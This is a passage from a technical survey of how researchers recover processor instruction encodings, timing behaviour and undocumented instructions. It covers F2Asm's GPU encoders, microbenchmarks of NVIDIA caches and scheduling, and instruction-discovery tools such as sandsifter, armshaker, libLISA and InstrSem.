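Gai, like Hayes and colleagues, ran this test on the files the program had learned from. Once training ends without a contradiction, the algebra guarantees the correct word for every training example, as a lookup table would. F2Asm was bound to encode every instruction in the 3,225 files, because it had built its basis from them, so this result doesn't support Gai's argument that rejecting unsupported instructions did not limit coverage. The test is better evidence that F2Asm can parse the text, handle addresses and rebuild complete files without mistakes, which are substantial tasks for an assembler. It doesn't show how well the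 learned maps extend to new code.

Training reduced about 213 million observations to about 1.06 million basis rows, a factor of 200. Only part of this reduction comes from the affine structure. The rest comes from compiled programs repeating the same instructions, which a lookup table would also store only once. The final repository is even smaller because F2Asm combines groups that can share a map. In the encoder for the five Blackwell targets, combining groups and pooling the targets cut about 1.04 million rows to 75,692.

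The Blackwell encoder tested whether five targets share an encoding, which individual files could not show. Gai pooled 18,015 files for these targets, with 128 million observations, and left the target out of the maps' inputs. If two targets had encoded the same instruction differently, the pooled equations should have contradicted each other wherever the observations overlapped, but they never did. This is strong evidence for the 49,566 narrow groups of instructions that occurred in both branches of the family. Another 28,360 groups occurred in only one branch, so they could not be compared. The result also doesn't apply to every chip sold as Blackwell. *basalt*, an independent assembler for the consumer cards, lists the data-centre chips as incompatible because their encoding is different.

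To test new code, Gai first held back some Rubin files. The set-up guaranteed that the training files covered every query in the held-out files, so the test could reveal wrong predictions but not how often F2Asm would be unable to encode an instruction.

Gai tested the Rubin encoder on unseen code from NVIDIA's cuTile and from GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules. It supported 81.5% of the instructions in one and 85.4% in the other. An instruction is unsupported if its combination of form and modifiers is missing from F2Asm's known examples, even if each modifier appears there separately, or if its operands contain a bit whose effect those examples don't determine.

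Adding 1,504 basis rows from the new code made all 17,159 unsupported queries encodable, about 11 queries per row. No method of this kind could have used fewer rows, because each observation adds at most one dimension and the queries needed 1,504 dimensions missing from the old basis. F2Asm did not have to retrain on the old files, because the stored rows already contained everything it had learned from them. But somebody had to supply new examples with correct words, and another library might contain queries that the enlarged basis does not support.

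*basalt* met a similar gap with a different method, based on flipping bits. In self-reported results, it encoded 87.5% of 5.2 million unseen library instructions exactly, refused the rest, and got none wrong. Earlier, less cautious versions made eight kinds of mistake, such as writing part of a register number into the bit that selects the register set. In every case, the disassembler turned the faulty word back into the right text, even though the word would have computed something else. Converting text to a word and back is therefore a poor test of an assembler. Disassembling the compiler's original word, reassembling it, and comparing the bits can catch these mistakes.

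### A basis without meanings

The rows in F2Asm's basis span the encodings it has observed. Most of these rows are not whole instructions, and the basis is not a list of operations. F2Asm can use any other set of rows that spans the same space. In the four-bit example, we could keep the first three observations, 1100, 1000 and 1010, instead of the tidier 1000, 0100 and 0010. Both sets support the same eight inputs and give the same output for each, so nothing in the data makes either one the true basis. Which directions a method picks matters a great deal, however, to someone looking for meaningful directions in a neural network's activations.

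The individual rows can be hard to interpret for the same reason. One row in the HMMA map combines a bit of D's register number with the corresponding bits for A and C, so its output changes all three register fields at once. F2Asm would reject the same instruction with R0 instead of R4 as the destination because it could not determine which part of the change belonged to D, unless one of the 11 rows that the example did not use separates these three bits. A person would probably guess correctly from the layout of other instructions, but F2Asm does not guess.

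The readable vocabulary comes from NVIDIA's disassembler, nvdisasm, which divides each instruction into an operation, modifiers and operands before any learning starts. F2Asm only learns how these map to bits. If somebody replaced every HMMA in the training text with the same meaningless word, F2Asm would learn the same encodings. It would also reproduce every byte of a program without information about what the program computes.

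Recovering what the instructions do is separate from learning their encodings. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) translates SASS into LLVM IR, a language that many compilers and analysis tools share, so that these tools can examine GPU programs. The translation required reconstructing the meanings of 47 Turing-generation instructions, even though a disassembler could already print all their names.

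## What do timing measurements on GPUs reveal that the disassembler does not?

Someone with an assembler such as CuAssembler or F2Asm can write SASS instructions by hand, but still has to find out how the chip runs them. For a multiply-and-add, nvdisasm prints "FFMA R11, R10, R12, R14". This line doesn't give the number of cycles before R11 holds the result, or indicate that reading R10, R12 and R14 together can delay the next instruction. It also doesn't describe the chip's caches, small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data and instructions. Researchers measure such properties with microbenchmarks, very short programs whose running time or result depends on one property of the hardware.

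### How scheduling moved from the chip to the compiler

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Every thread in a warp executes the same instruction on its own data, and when one warp has to wait, a scheduler on the chip can pick an instruction from another. On NVIDIA's Fermi GPUs, the hardware also worked out when each instruction could safely start. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Maggioni and colleagues, 2019) reports that Kepler left most of these decisions to the compiler. This let NVIDIA use a smaller, simpler scheduler that needed less power. The compiler stores its decisions in the machine code as control bits.

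| Generation | Place of the control bits | Control bits per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi | none, as the hardware schedules | 0 |
| Kepler | one 64-bit word for every seven instructions | 8 |
| Maxwell and Pascal | one 64-bit word for every three instructions | 21 |
| Volta and Turing | inside each 128-bit instruction | 21 |

The 21 bits form six fields, which Jia, Maggioni and colleagues (2018) describe in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Volta GPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*:

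| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stall cycles | 4 | how long the warp waits before its next instruction, from 0 to 15 cycles |
| Yield flag | 1 | whether the scheduler should switch to another warp |
| Write barrier | 3 | which of six barriers stays closed until this instruction has written its result |
| Read barrier | 3 | which barrier stays closed until this instruction has read its registers |
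| Wait mask | 6 | which barriers must be open before this instruction can start |
| Reuse flags | 4 | which operands to keep in a small cache for the next instructions |

The disassembler shows the reuse flags as a suffix on the operand. That leaves 17 bits, the same number that F2Asm excludes from its equations.

The compiler uses the stall field for instructions that always take the same time. If an addition takes four cycles and the next instruction needs the result, the compiler gives the addition a stall of 4. With one unrelated instruction in between, a stall of 3 is enough. Loads from memory need the barriers because their duration depends on where the data is. For example, if a load closes barrier 3, the addition that uses the loaded value has bit 3 set in its wait mask. The read barrier prevents later instructions from overwriting a register before a slow instruction, such as a store,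 has read it.

Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, found the existing descriptions of these fields ambiguous or incomplete, so they tested each field on Ampere, the generation after Turing. They found that the barriers are counters that can reach 63. Each instruction assigned to a counter adds one after it starts and subtracts one when it finishes, so several loads can share a counter. This also explains how one form of DEPBAR can wait until a counter has fallen to a given number, such as three. The increase takes effect one cycle late, so if the next instruction depends on a load, the load also needs a stall of at least 2.

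Jia and colleagues report that a yield flag of 1 keeps the scheduler on the current warp, while Huerta and colleagues report that setting the flag makes it switch to another warp. They may differ only in notation, since an assembler can show a flag as set when the hardware stores a 0.

### Lowering the stall until the answer is wrong

Jia and colleagues used the stall field to measure latency without a clock. They followed an instruction A with an instruction B that used A's result, then lowered A's stall one cycle at a time until B gave a wrong answer. The shortest stall that gave the right answer is A's latency.

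Suppose R1 holds 0, instruction A puts 7 in R1, and instruction B then adds 1 to R1. If A's latency is four cycles, B gives 8 with a stall of four cycles. With a stall of three, B reads R1 too early and gives 1. The old and new values have to differ, because if R1 already held 7, B would give 8 with any stall.

FFMA has a latency of four cycles on Volta and six on Pascal. Double-precision additions and multiplications take eight cycles on Volta. A programmer who used Volta's FFMA latency on a Pascal chip could therefore get wrong results even if the instruction's name and operands were correct.

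This test also shows what the field means. Huerta and colleagues confirmed on Ampere that the result is wrong when the stall is too short, so the hardware evidently relies on the compiler's number. If the hardware checked whether R1 was ready, a short stall would at worst waste time and B would still give 8.

### Reading the clock around a few instructions

Most other tests use the GPU's cycle counter. The researcher reads the counter, runs a few instructions, reads it again, then repeats the run with one thing changed. They write the instructions directly in SASS because NVIDIA's compiler may reorder instructions or choose different registers.

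Huerta and colleagues used this method to study register banks. The registers of each of the four parts of a GPU core sit in two banks, one for even-numbered registers and one for odd-numbered ones. The test program has six instructions:

1. read the clock
2. NOP, which does nothing
3. FFMA R11, R10, R12, R14
4. FFMA R13, R16, RX, RY
5. NOP
6. read the clock

The scheduler can start one instruction per cycle, so the two clock readings are at least five cycles apart. Huerta and colleagues changed only RX and RY.

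| RX and RY | Even registers that the second FFMA reads | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| R19 and R21 | 1 | 5 |
| R18 and R21 | 2 | 6 |
| R18 and R20 | 3 | 7 |

In their explanation, each bank can deliver one register per cycle to a warp, and an FFMA has three cycles in which to read its operands. The first FFMA reads R10, R12 and R14, all even, so it occupies the even bank in cycles 1, 2 and 3. The second would normally read in cycles 2, 3 and 4, when the even bank is free only in cycle 4. That is enough if RX is R19 and RY is R21, because only R16 then comes from the even bank. If RX is R18, the second FFMA needs the even bank twice and has to start reading one cycle later, or two cycles later if RY is also even.

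Huerta and colleagues then removed the second NOP, and the last clock reading was no longer late, although the registers still conflicted. The scheduler therefore starts an FFMA without checking whether the banks are free, and the FFMA waits at a later stage. They ran many more such tests and could not find a rule for reading registers that fitted all of them, but the rule they adopted fits almost all.

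An earlier test had led Jia and colleagues to a different explanation. They timed long runs of "FFMA R6, R97, R99, RX" on Volta and found them slower whenever RX was odd. They concluded that each bank was 64 bits wide and could deliver two 32-bit values per cycle, so only a third value from the same bank caused a delay. A year later, Jia and colleagues explained a nearly identical result on Turing by proposing that each bank had two 32-bit ports.

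A bank that delivers one value per cycle could produce the same result. On Volta and Turing, NVIDIA's compiler leaves two cycles between successive FFMAs, which gives such a bank time to deliver two values, so only the third would cause a delay. A plain multiplication, FMUL, can distinguish the two designs because it reads only two registers. On Ampere, Huerta and colleagues found that an FMUL with both registers in one bank took an extra cycle, which a bank with two ports would have avoided. Ampere's banks therefore deliver one value per cycle, though Volta's may be different.

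### What the caches revealed

Researchers were microbenchmarking NVIDIA chips before the chips had control bits. *Demystifying GPU Microarchitecture through Microbenchmarking* (Wong et al., 2010) measured undisclosed properties of the processing units and memory hierarchy of the GT200, a chip from before Fermi. Jia and colleagues extended this kind of work to Volta and Turing and combined it with the instruction encodings.

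Jia and colleagues used their measurements to edit the machine code of a small matrix multiplication on Volta. The edited code avoided bank conflicts and made better use of the reuse flags, and it ran 15.4% faster. On Turing, they found the same encoding as on Volta, with some new instructions. They also found which of the four schedulers in a core runs each warp. Two busy warps together reached about 73 billion operations per second when their numbers left different remainders after division by four, but only 46 to 49 billion when the remainders were the same, so a warp's number modulo 4 evidently determines its scheduler.

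To measure a cache, Jia and colleagues read an array twice and timed the second pass, which is fast throughout if the array fits in the cache. On Volta, slow reads began once the array exceeded 25 KiB, although the cache should have held 32 KiB. Larger cache settings also fell 7 KiB short, with 57 KiB instead of 64 and 121 instead of 128, and Turing had the same gap. They could not explain the gap, but guessed that it came from a new rule for choosing which data to discard.

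Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*. They extended CuAssembler to the Hopper generation and worked with single cache lines, the 128-byte blocks in which this cache stores data. A line's address usually restricts it to a small group of places in the cache, called a set. They loaded the line at address 0, then other lines from its set, and then timed a second load from address 0. After three other lines, the second load still took 31 cycles. After four, it was much slower because the first line was no longer in the cache. Each set therefore holds four lines.

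They also worked out how the chip maps an address to a set. Each bit of the set number is the XOR of certain address bits (twelve for the lowest bit), so the rule is the same kind of equation over F₂ that F2Asm solves. The rule gave the right set for all 15,873 addresses they had measured.

They then filled the sets one by one and found the same 7 KiB gap in all nine settings of the cache. The chip began discarding lines before any set held more than four, so the gap could not come from a rule for replacing lines within a set. The cache has four slices, each with its own storage, and a slice can run out of space for data while some of its sets still have room. It then discards a line from another set. But this doesn't explain why the slices run out 7 KiB early. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the missing space is a buffer for incoming lines. This is a better-supported guess than before,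 but it is not proven.

A test of the constant caches, which hold read-only values, shows how a measurement can rule out a hypothesis. The researchers filled a set with lines A, B, C and D in that order, read A again, and then loaded a fifth line, E. If the cache discarded the line that had gone unused for longest, it would have discarded B, but it discarded C. This fits a simpler rule, in which the cache tracks which pair of lines was used last, and which line was used last within each pair. It then discards the older line from the other pair. Here A and B were the pair used last, so the cache discarded C, which had been used before D.

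For a larger cache shared by several cores, the researchers ruled out this rule and two other standard ones but did not find one that worked.

### Comparing the model with a real GPU

Measurements can all be correct and still leave out something that slows real programs down. Huerta and colleagues therefore built their findings into Accel-sim, a GPU simulator that predicts how many cycles a program will take. They compared its predictions with a real NVIDIA RTX A6000 on 143 benchmarks (83 applications, some with several inputs).

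They measured error as the mean absolute percentage error, which is the absolute difference between predicted and measured cycles, as a percentage of measured cycles, averaged over all benchmarks. The result was 13.98%, compared with 32.22% for the existing version of Accel-sim. The worst error on any benchmark fell from 543% to 62%. The average error was 17% to 18% on three other Ampere cards and 19.73% on a Turing card.

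The 13.98% error is slightly optimistic, because Huerta and colleagues used the same card and benchmarks to choose part of the model. They could not determine how the chip fetches instructions in advance, so they assumed a simple buffer and tried several sizes. A buffer of 16 entries gave the lowest error, compared with 14.35% for 32 entries and 14.67% for eight. The error was 56.61% with no advance fetching, so much of the model's accuracy depends on a component whose design they guessed.

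Wang and colleagues replaced this simulator's memory system, which reduced the average prediction error over four GPUs from 31.69% to 22.24%. Their baseline already used the cache sizes and memory speeds that NVIDIA publishes, so the gain came from the recovered mechanisms. But a correct mechanism doesn't always improve the prediction. On the H20, a Hopper card, the new model of the first-level cache lowered the average error only from 27.58% to 27.36%. For a softmax over a language model's vocabulary, the full set of changes raised the error from 2.39% to 19.24%. The original error was probably so low because errors in different parts of the simulator had cancelled out.

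### Different mechanisms, same number of cycles

Total running time is a poor guide to the mechanism for the same reason. Huerta and colleagues simulated several register designs. Their own, with one read port per bank and a small cache for reused operands, had an average error of 13.98%. A design with two ports and no cache had a slightly lower error, 13.38%, even though their FMUL test contradicts that design. Which design was more accurate also depended on the program. On a program that does almost nothing but arithmetic, the two-port design had an error of 28.97% and theirs had 2.82%. On a matrix multiplication, the two-port design had an error of 0.97% and theirs had 9.72%.

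They also simulated a GPU that ignores the control bits and has the hardware track which registers are ready. The average error rose only to 14.87%. It would be hard to tell a chip that checks its registers from one that doesn't by running times alone. The stall test can distinguish them because it produces a wrong answer only on the chip that doesn't check.

Even an exact numerical match can leave several explanations. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how many slices the H20's second-level cache has. Two simultaneous updates take longer if they go to the same slice, so they timed all 1,048,576 ordered pairs of 1,024 addresses and found 12,288 slow ones. With equally used slices, this would imply 1,048,576 / 12,288 = 85.33 slices, which is impossible. They inferred that the chip first computes one of 128 destinations and then maps these onto 96 slices, of which 64 receive one destination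 and 32 receive two. The share of slow pairs would then be

(64 × 1² + 32 × 2²) / 128² = 192 / 16,384 = 1.17%

which is exactly what they measured. But 97 slices would fit equally well if 67 received one destination, 29 received two and one received three, since 67 + 116 + 9 is also 192. The count alone can't exclude this. Wang and colleagues had other evidence for 96, including the delays from different cores, which sorted the slices in each half of the cache into six groups of eight.

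An encoding leaves much less room for such alternatives. Each example specifies 128 bits, and a wrong rule usually gets some of them wrong, so the researcher can see where it fails. A cycle count is a single number that many parts of the chip affect. The researcher can only compare mechanisms that somebody has thought of, and one that fits well may still be wrong because nobody has thought of the right one.

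### An exact model of the sine instruction

Microbenchmarks can measure the results of instructions as well as their timing. In *SFU-Sim*, Xie and Su (2026) tried to reproduce every bit of the results of MUFU, a family of instructions that approximate functions such as sine, logarithm and square root. NVIDIA publishes limits on the error of these instructions, but two chips could stay within the same limits and still return different bits.

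The disassembly shows that a separate instruction converts the angle from radians into turns before MUFU.SIN computes the sine, so MUFU.SIN needs only the fraction of a turn. Some inputs that shared the first 24 bits of this fraction gave different results, but inputs that shared the first 25 always gave the same one. The instruction therefore uses only the first 25 bits, two to select a quarter of the turn and 23 to give the position within it.

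Published designs for such hardware divide the range into 32, 64 or 128 segments and approximate the curve in each with a quadratic formula. To find the number of segments, Xie and Su cut the quarter-turn into 128 blocks and fitted a quadratic to each pair of neighbouring blocks, first the pairs starting at even-numbered blocks and then those starting at odd-numbered blocks. With 64 segments, every even pair would be one segment, and every odd pair would straddle a boundary and fit worse. With 32, only every second odd pair would straddle a boundary. With 128, all pairs would. The measured errors matched the pattern for 64 segments.

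No ordinary way of rounding the square in the quadratic formula reproduced the results. A correction between 0 and 7 reproduced them, but it needed its own table. Xie and Su noticed that the correction exactly matched the amount a multiplier would lose by leaving out the smallest terms of the square, so they replaced the table with that rule.

They compared the finished model with an A100, an RTX 4060 and a Blackwell card. For the eight functions on ordinary 32-bit numbers, they tried all 4.3 billion possible inputs on each card and found no mismatch. The coefficients for these functions take less than 10 KB, while a table of all the results would take about 128 GiB.

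Xie and Su still don't claim to know how the chip is built. The table of corrections and the shortened multiplication give the same results for every input, so no test of the results could distinguish them. This doesn't matter for predicting results, because the model has been correct on every possible input. A timing model can't be tested this completely, because the time a load takes depends on what earlier instructions left in the caches and what other warps are doing, and nobody can test every combination.

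## How are undocumented instructions found and explained by running them?

Xie and Su could test every input of MUFU because NVIDIA's disassembler had already shown that the instruction existed. Researchers who look for undocumented instructions don't have a list of them, so they have to run bit patterns on a chip to learn which ones are instructions, and then run those again under different conditions to work out what they do.

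### Finding the end of an unknown instruction

An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, so there are far too many possible values to try. Skipping most of them requires knowing where each instruction ends. A disassembler can't give the length of an instruction it wasn't written to recognize, so sandsifter, a program Domas published in 2017, uses the processor's memory protection to find the length.

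Operating systems divide memory into blocks called pages and can forbid the processor to execute code from some of them. sandsifter places a candidate instruction across the boundary between an executable page and a forbidden one, with only the first byte in the executable page, and tries to run it. If the processor needs another byte, it reports a page fault at the boundary. sandsifter then moves the candidate back by one byte and tries again. For the bytes 0F 6A 60 6A 79 6D, the fault at the boundary disappears when four bytes lie in the executable page, so the instruction is four bytes long.

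Other errors show whether an instruction exists. An "undefined opcode" error means it doesn't. A permission error means it exists but only privileged code, such as the operating system, may use it. sandsifter can therefore detect instructions that it isn't allowed to execute. It can also measure the length of byte sequences that aren't instructions. For example, the processor reads all seven bytes of 9A 13 06 5B 80 00 D7 before rejecting them.

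The search starts with 15 zero bytes. The processor treats the first two as an instruction, so sandsifter increments the second byte: 00 01, 00 02, 00 03. At 00 04 the instruction length changes to three bytes, and sandsifter starts incrementing the third. At 00 04 05 the length changes to seven, because a four-byte address follows, and it increments the seventh. When it has tried all 256 values of a byte, it goes back to the previous byte, so it tries only about a thousand values of the address instead of 4.3 billion. Domas reports that this reduced the search to about 100 million candidates.

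The shortcut can miss instructions. In Craaijo's version of the search, the steps grow from 1 to 256 when nothing changes for long enough. He gives the example of a range from 1B00 to 1CFF in which only 1C05 is valid. The search jumps from 1C00 to 1D00 and misses 1C05.

Domas ran sandsifter on nine processors and compared the results with Capstone, a widely used disassembler. If a sequence ran but Capstone couldn't decode it, he had probably found an undocumented instruction. If Capstone gave a different length from the processor, he had probably found a bug in Capstone. He reports undocumented instructions in all the major processors, but some look harmless. Several seem to duplicate documented instructions, and Intel had by then added others to its manual, including a group first listed in December 2016 as reserved instructions that do nothing.

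Some of the bugs were more serious. When a certain jump has the prefix byte 66 in a 64-bit program, Intel chips read a four-byte distance and AMD chips read a two-byte one. Domas names seven common tools that handle this jump differently from Intel's hardware. He used this difference to write a program that prints "benign" in QEMU, a popular emulator, and "malicious" on a real Intel processor. On another chip, which he didn't name, a single instruction from an ordinary program locked up the whole processor.

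### The same search on Arm

When every instruction is 32 bits long, there are no lengths to measure, and a computer can go through all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit words. *Uncovering Hidden Instructions in Armv8-A Implementations* (Strupe and Kumar, 2020) did this with a program called armshaker. For each word, armshaker first uses a disassembler to check whether the instruction is defined. It runs only the undefined ones, which make up 64.3% of the words in Arm's 64-bit instruction set and 12.2% in the older 32-bit set, A32. Linux should then report an illegal instruction. If it doesn't, armshaker records the word as a hidden instruction.

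Strupe and Kumar tested two emulators and five devices with chips from four companies. They found no hidden instructions in the 64-bit set. In the two older sets, A32 and the mixed 16- and 32-bit set T32, every device had between 15 and 2,199 hidden encodings, and all of these encodings came from Linux.

Most came from the way Linux handles SETEND, an outdated 16-bit instruction. When the chip rejects a word, Linux checks whether it should imitate the instruction in software. For SETEND, it compared only the lower 16 bits. The undefined 32-bit word EAA0B650 ends in B650, the code for a SETEND, so Linux carried out that instruction. This mistake explains 2,184 hidden encodings on each of two devices. The chips had rejected these words correctly, but a program running under Linux could not have detected this. QEMU had another 69,632 hidden encodings in each of the older sets, because its decoder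 ignored bits it should have checked.

Both searches count an instruction as undocumented if the disassembler doesn't recognize it, which is only roughly right. Strupe and Kumar stopped using Capstone because it rejected too many valid Arm instructions, and they had to correct errors in its replacement. The opposite error is harder to notice, because armshaker never runs an undefined word that the disassembler wrongly accepts.

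### From a word that runs to a formula

sandsifter and armshaker show that an instruction exists, but somebody still has to work out what it does. Two later programs automate much of this work. Craaijo, Verbeek and Ravindran published libLISA in 2024, and a group at the CISPA research centre in Germany published *InstrSem* in August 2026. Both run an instruction in many different states, look for formulas that explain the changes, and flip bits of the instruction to find its fields.

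Craaijo's paper uses the two-byte x86 instruction 00 D8 as an example. It adds BL to AL, which are the lowest bytes of two larger registers. Suppose we know only that 00 D8 is a valid instruction.

We first find out which parts of the state matter. We run the instruction, change one register, and run it again. Changing BL affects the value that AL has afterwards, and so does changing AL itself. Changing CL has no effect on it. The new value of AL is therefore a function of the old AL and BL, and the same test shows that some flags also depend on these two. Now we need values that tell possible functions apart:

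| AL before | BL before | AL after | Carry flag | Zero flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| 156 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first row suggests addition. The second shows that a sum too large for the register wraps round instead of stopping at 255. If x and y are the old values of AL and BL, all three rows fit these formulas:

new AL = (x + y) mod 256

carry flag = 1 if x + y > 255, otherwise 0

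zero flag = 1 if (x + y) mod 256 = 0, otherwise 0

The instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, also increases by two each time, because the instruction is two bytes long.

Next we flip the bits and watch how each flip changes the behaviour, whereas Hayes and colleagues watched how it changed the disassembler's text. The second byte, D8, is 11011000 in binary.

| Second byte after one flip | What the instruction now does |
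|---|---|
| 11011001 | adds BL to CL |
| 11011010 | adds BL to DL |
| 11010000 | adds DL to AL |
| 11001000 | adds CL to AL |

The lowest two bits evidently choose the register that receives the sum, and the fourth and fifth bits from the right choose the register added to it. Flips in the first byte have other effects. If it becomes 00001000, the result is the bitwise OR of AL and BL, and the carry flag is 0 whatever they contain, so the flipped bit belongs to the opcode.

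Each two-bit field has one value that no single flip produces, so we also test one word for each of those two values. We can then write the second byte as 110bb0aa, where aa and bb are the two register fields. This pattern covers 16 instructions, although we have run only seven of them.

The other nine are a prediction, which libLISA tests by looking for an instruction that fits the pattern but gives a different result from the original when their operands hold the same values. If it finds any, it removes from the pattern the bit that most often differs in these cases. Craaijo illustrates this with an imaginary four-bit instruction in which one bit seems to select the destination register. An input of 5 gives 10 when the bit is set but 37 when it is clear, so the bit must also change the operation, and libLISA stops treating it as a register field.

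A confirmed pattern also speeds up the search, because libLISA can skip every word the pattern covers. For an instruction that loads a 64-bit constant into one of 16 registers, one pattern covers 2⁶⁸ words.

*InstrSem* finds formulas for one encoding and then generalises to the whole instruction. libLISA instead builds the pattern first, using only information about which registers affect which others, and then looks for formulas that hold for the whole group.

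### How libLISA finds a formula

libLISA doesn't invent formulas from nothing. It has 143 templates for numbers and 553 for conditions, most of them simple expressions with blanks, such as one value plus another. It fills each blank with an input or with a constant from a short list: 0 to 16, the multiples of 8 up to 64, and the numbers one below those multiples. These are the numbers one would expect in operations on bytes and bits.

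More complicated behaviour needs several templates. For example, a conditional jump may add one number to the instruction pointer if a combination of flags is set and another if it isn't. libLISA finds the parts of the condition and the two sums separately, then combines them in a decision tree. This is much faster than searching for the whole expression at once.

libLISA then tests the formula on the processor with up to two million random states. If the processor's result differs from the formula's for any state, libLISA adds that state to its examples and looks for a new formula. It accepts a formula that passes all the tests, and gives up after two attempts of 7.5 minutes each.

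Ordinary random numbers would make this test weak. Adding 1 to a 32-bit number carries out of the top bit only if all 32 bits are 1, which happens once in 4.3 billion random choices. libLISA therefore shifts a random 64-bit number left by a random number of places and then right by another, and sometimes negates the result. This produces many more numbers with long runs of zeros or ones.

Even so, some cases are too rare for libLISA's tests to catch. The instruction VPTEST sets the zero flag if certain bits of a 256-bit register are all zero. In one variant, libLISA never tested a register with 256 zeros, so it concluded that the flag was always 0. In another case, nine bits had to be zero for a flag to be set, but libLISA's formula checked only eight of them, because no test had a 1 in the ninth bit and zeros in the other eight.

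### What libLISA recovered

Craaijo and his co-authors ran libLISA on five kinds of x86-64 core: two from AMD processors, one from an Intel Xeon, and the fast and efficient cores of a single Intel i9-13900. Each run took between 7 and 21 weeks. On each core, libLISA found about 118,000 groups of instructions, where a group is one pattern like 110bb0aa, and formulas for about 89% of the groups.

One test of whether the search was complete used 3.19 million instructions from Linux programs. libLISA had found 99.99% of those within its scope and 97.36% of the total. But the sample covered only about 5,000 groups of instructions, or 4% of the groups libLISA had found. A second test, with 7.7 million randomly generated instructions, gave a similar result and covered about 8,000 groups. The search seems to miss very few common instructions, but these samples provide little evidence about rare ones.

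They checked the formulas against an existing model of x86-64 by Dasgupta and colleagues, who had spent eight person-months extending an earlier, partly automatic model by hand to cover 3,155 instruction variants. About half of these variants could be compared.

| Outcome on each kind of core | Number of variants |
|---|---|
| The two models agree | 1,469 to 1,558 |
| They disagree, and the older model is wrong | 18 to 28 |
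| They disagree, and libLISA is wrong | 3 to 7 |

Most of the rest were outside libLISA's search or contained operations for which it had no templates. Craaijo's conclusion gives three to seven wrong variants "per run", but only among the roughly 1,500 variants that the researchers could compare. That is an error rate between 0.2% and 0.4%, which is impressive for a program that had no manual to work from. Each run also produced about 11,000 groups that the older model doesn't cover, and nobody knows how many of those are wrong.

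The researchers also used the formulas to emulate six small Linux programs and compared every step with the real processor. All 1.24 million steps matched. They had implemented three instructions by hand in the emulator and told it to ignore four others, so this was not quite a test of libLISA alone.

Running the instructions also shows what they do where the manual leaves the result undefined, at least for one kind of core. In Craaijo's example, a program rotates an eight-bit register by nine places and then tests the overflow flag, whose value Intel's manual leaves undefined. If the register starts at 0x80, the program calls the operating system on an AMD 3900X but not on an Intel Xeon. libLISA found formulas for about 90% of the groups with undefined results. Its models also show which groups behave differently on different cores, so a program could identify a processor from how it runs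 a few instructions.

On both AMD chips, libLISA found about 2,570 undocumented groups, all of which match the documented instruction VPERMQ except that one bit is 0 when it should be 1. AMD's decoder apparently doesn't check that bit. libLISA found nothing undocumented on Intel's cores. However, it used Intel's own disassembly library to decide what counted as documented, and libLISA acknowledges that this library might accept a secret instruction.

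libLISA leaves out much of x86-64. It doesn't find formulas for floating-point arithmetic, and it excludes privileged instructions, timing and the way several cores share memory. It also excludes most prefixes, since allowing them would have made the search at least 84 times longer. The i9-13900 had a hardware bug called Reptar that appears only with one of the excluded prefixes. Craaijo argues that libLISA would have detected the bug if it had allowed that prefix, because the bug makes the result unpredictable.

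### What InstrSem recovered

libLISA runs only on x86-64, though its authors expect the method to work elsewhere. The CISPA group designed *InstrSem* for many instruction sets. To add one, a user supplies a small description of the architecture and a program that can run single instructions on it. The group tested it on RISC-V, 64-bit Arm, part of x86-64 and a macro language from Logitech, which shows that the "processor" may be an interpreter. They also tested it on LA64, the instruction set of the Chinese chip maker Loongson.

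On RISC-V, *InstrSem* reports correct semantics for over 97.81% of the basic 64-bit instruction set. *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Hetterich, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which explains how to repeat the experiments, claims 34 of 38 integer instructions, or 89%. The first figure can't be a share of the same 38 instructions, because 37 of 38 is 97.4% and 38 of 38 is 100%. It may be a share of encodings, where an instruction with a long constant counts far more than one with three register fields, but neither source explains the difference.

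Inference of two instructions, SLTI and SLTIU, fails in some runs and succeeds in others. Each instruction compares a register with a constant and returns only 0 or 1. A random test reveals little about such a comparison unless the two numbers happen to be close, which may be why success depends on luck.

On LA64, *InstrSem* recovered 136 instructions in 77 hours. They cover 1,009,055,744 encodings, nearly a quarter of all 32-bit words. The average is 34 minutes and 7.4 million encodings per instruction, so almost all the coverage comes from generalising beyond the words that the program ran. Hetterich and colleagues tell users to expect at least 600 million encodings in the first ten hours. If the 77-hour run started at that speed, it added encodings only about a tenth as fast afterwards. The number of encodings is therefore a poor measure of how many rarer instructions are still missing.

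*InstrSem* also found undocumented vector instructions, which work on several numbers at once, and some instructions that crash QEMU. The crashes matter because most of the published experiments run in QEMU and not on a chip, so the program recovers the rules a programmer wrote into the emulator, which may differ from the hardware. For example, according to a bug report, QEMU decoded floating-point comparisons too leniently for LoongArch, the family that includes LA64, and accepted instructions that don't exist on Loongson's 3A5000 processor. An analyst who used only QEMU would have added them to the instruction set.

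### Three cases with other kinds of access

Both programs need to set and read the processor's registers freely. Researchers who work on a small embedded chip often can't do that, but they may be able to change its firmware and see what happens.

*Black box reverse engineering for unknown/custom instruction sets*, a 2016 REcon talk, is about the ADF7242, a radio chip from Analog Devices with its own eight-bit processor. The speaker had a data sheet that didn't list the processor's instructions, a firmware module of only 1,369 bytes, and a cheap cable for loading code onto the chip. The module was too small for most statistical methods, so he began with the structure that firmware usually has.

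The module starts with a row of two-byte entries, followed by a row of three-byte entries. The values in the two-byte entries go up by one each time, as we would expect if each entry were a jump to the three-byte entry with the same number. If the second row starts b bytes after the first, entry k is at position 2k in the first row and b + 3k in the second. The distance between the two is b + k, which also goes up by one each time.

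The three-byte entries start with 0F. The speaker plotted the two bytes after every 0F in the module and found one cluster near 0 and another near 32,768. A processor this small would hardly need such a large range of addresses. He concluded that the top bit separated jumps from calls and was not part of the address. Without that bit, all the addresses fell in a plausible range. This is still a guess from bytes, but on this chip one could test it by changing that bit in the module and checking whether execution returns to the next instruction, as it should after a call but not after a jump.

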